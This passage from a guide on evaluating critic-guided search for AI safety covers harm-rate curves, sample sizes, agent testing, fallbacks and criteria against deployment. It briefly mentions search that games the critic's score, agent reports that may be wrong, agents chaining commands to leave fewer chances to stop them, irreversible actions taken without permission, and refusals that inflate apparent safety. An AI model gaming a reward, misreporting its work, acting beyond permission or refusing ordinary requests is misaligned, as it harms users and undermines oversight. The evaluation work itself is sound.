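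3. At each level, plot the critic's average score beside the independent harm rate. Plot the refusal rate and the quality of answers to ordinary requests as well.
4. At equal cost, compare the guided system with the base model and with best-of-N using the same critic. Count the critic's computation and the text that the search discards. If the system has a safety filter, also include a random choice among the answers it accepts, which shows what the ranking adds.
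5. Read the worst answers at each level, and the answers that the critic scored highest but the judges called harmful.
6. Repeat the tests with the planned fallback switched on.
7. Repeat the whole protocol after any change to the base model, the critic, the filter or the search settings. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, changing the reward model alone reversed the effect of a wider search.

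The curves show whether search improves safety or only the critic's score. If the harm rate falls and then rises, the developer can keep the search strength well below the turning point. If the harm rate rises from the start while the critic's score improves, a prefix audit can help locate the error.

Measuring rare harms requires large samples. An evaluator needs about 2,300 independent answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 2% to 1%. Running the same prompts again helps less than adding new ones, but it shows how the harm is distributed across prompts. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, or that one prompt in 100 always produces one. In the second case, the evaluator can look for what those prompts have in common.

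For agents, the evaluator should use isolated copies of the environment and check what changed in the files, accounts and network traffic, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The evaluator should include failed runs and measure harm per task rather than per command, since guidance can change the number of commands. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, guided agents took 34 to 41 turns on average instead of 65 to 70, partly because the selectors preferred responses that chained several commands together. Chaining commands leaves fewer chances to stop the agent.

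### Choosing a fallback

When no candidate passes the safety filter, or the critic's estimates are too uncertain to choose between candidates, the system can return the base model's answer, refuse or ask a person. The base model's answer is suitable only if that model is known to be safe on similar prompts. On a harmful request, it may be the answer that the search was meant to prevent. Refusal is usually safer for a chat assistant, though it can leave someone without help they urgently need. An agent may also need to restore a saved state before it stops, because a half-finished task can do damage. Human review suits rare, serious decisions, but the reviewers need enough time. A system that handles 10,000 requests a day and flags 2% of them sends reviewers 200 cases a day.

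A fallback only helps if the uncertainty estimate flags the right cases. Suppose the system flags 5% of requests, and 10% of its answers to those would be harmful, compared with 0.5% of its other answers. About 1% of all answers would then be harmful, and refusing the flagged requests would roughly halve that rate. If the flags were unrelated to harm, refusing the same number of requests would remove only 5% of the harmful answers. The evaluator should count the critic's confident mistakes separately, since they never trigger the fallback.

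Reports should give the harm rate both for all requests and for those the system answered. Otherwise, a system that refuses half of all requests can look twice as safe even though its answers are no safer.

### Results that count against deployment

An evaluator should advise against using guided search for safety in any of these cases:

- The independent harm rate rises with search effort within the planned range, even if the critic's score improves.
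- At equal cost, the system is no safer than plain sampling or best-of-N with the same critic.
- The average harm rate falls, but the search produces severe failures that the base model does not.
- The improvement disappears when people or unrelated models judge the answers.
- Refusals or very short answers explain most of the gain, and ordinary users lose useful help.
- The agent takes an irreversible action without permission, and the fallback does not stop it.
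- The test is too small to rule out a harm rate that the developer would consider unacceptable.

The last case needs more testing before anyone decides. In the other cases, the developer may be able to fix the system by reducing search, replacing the critic or limiting which actions the agent can take, but must then put the repaired system through the protocol again.
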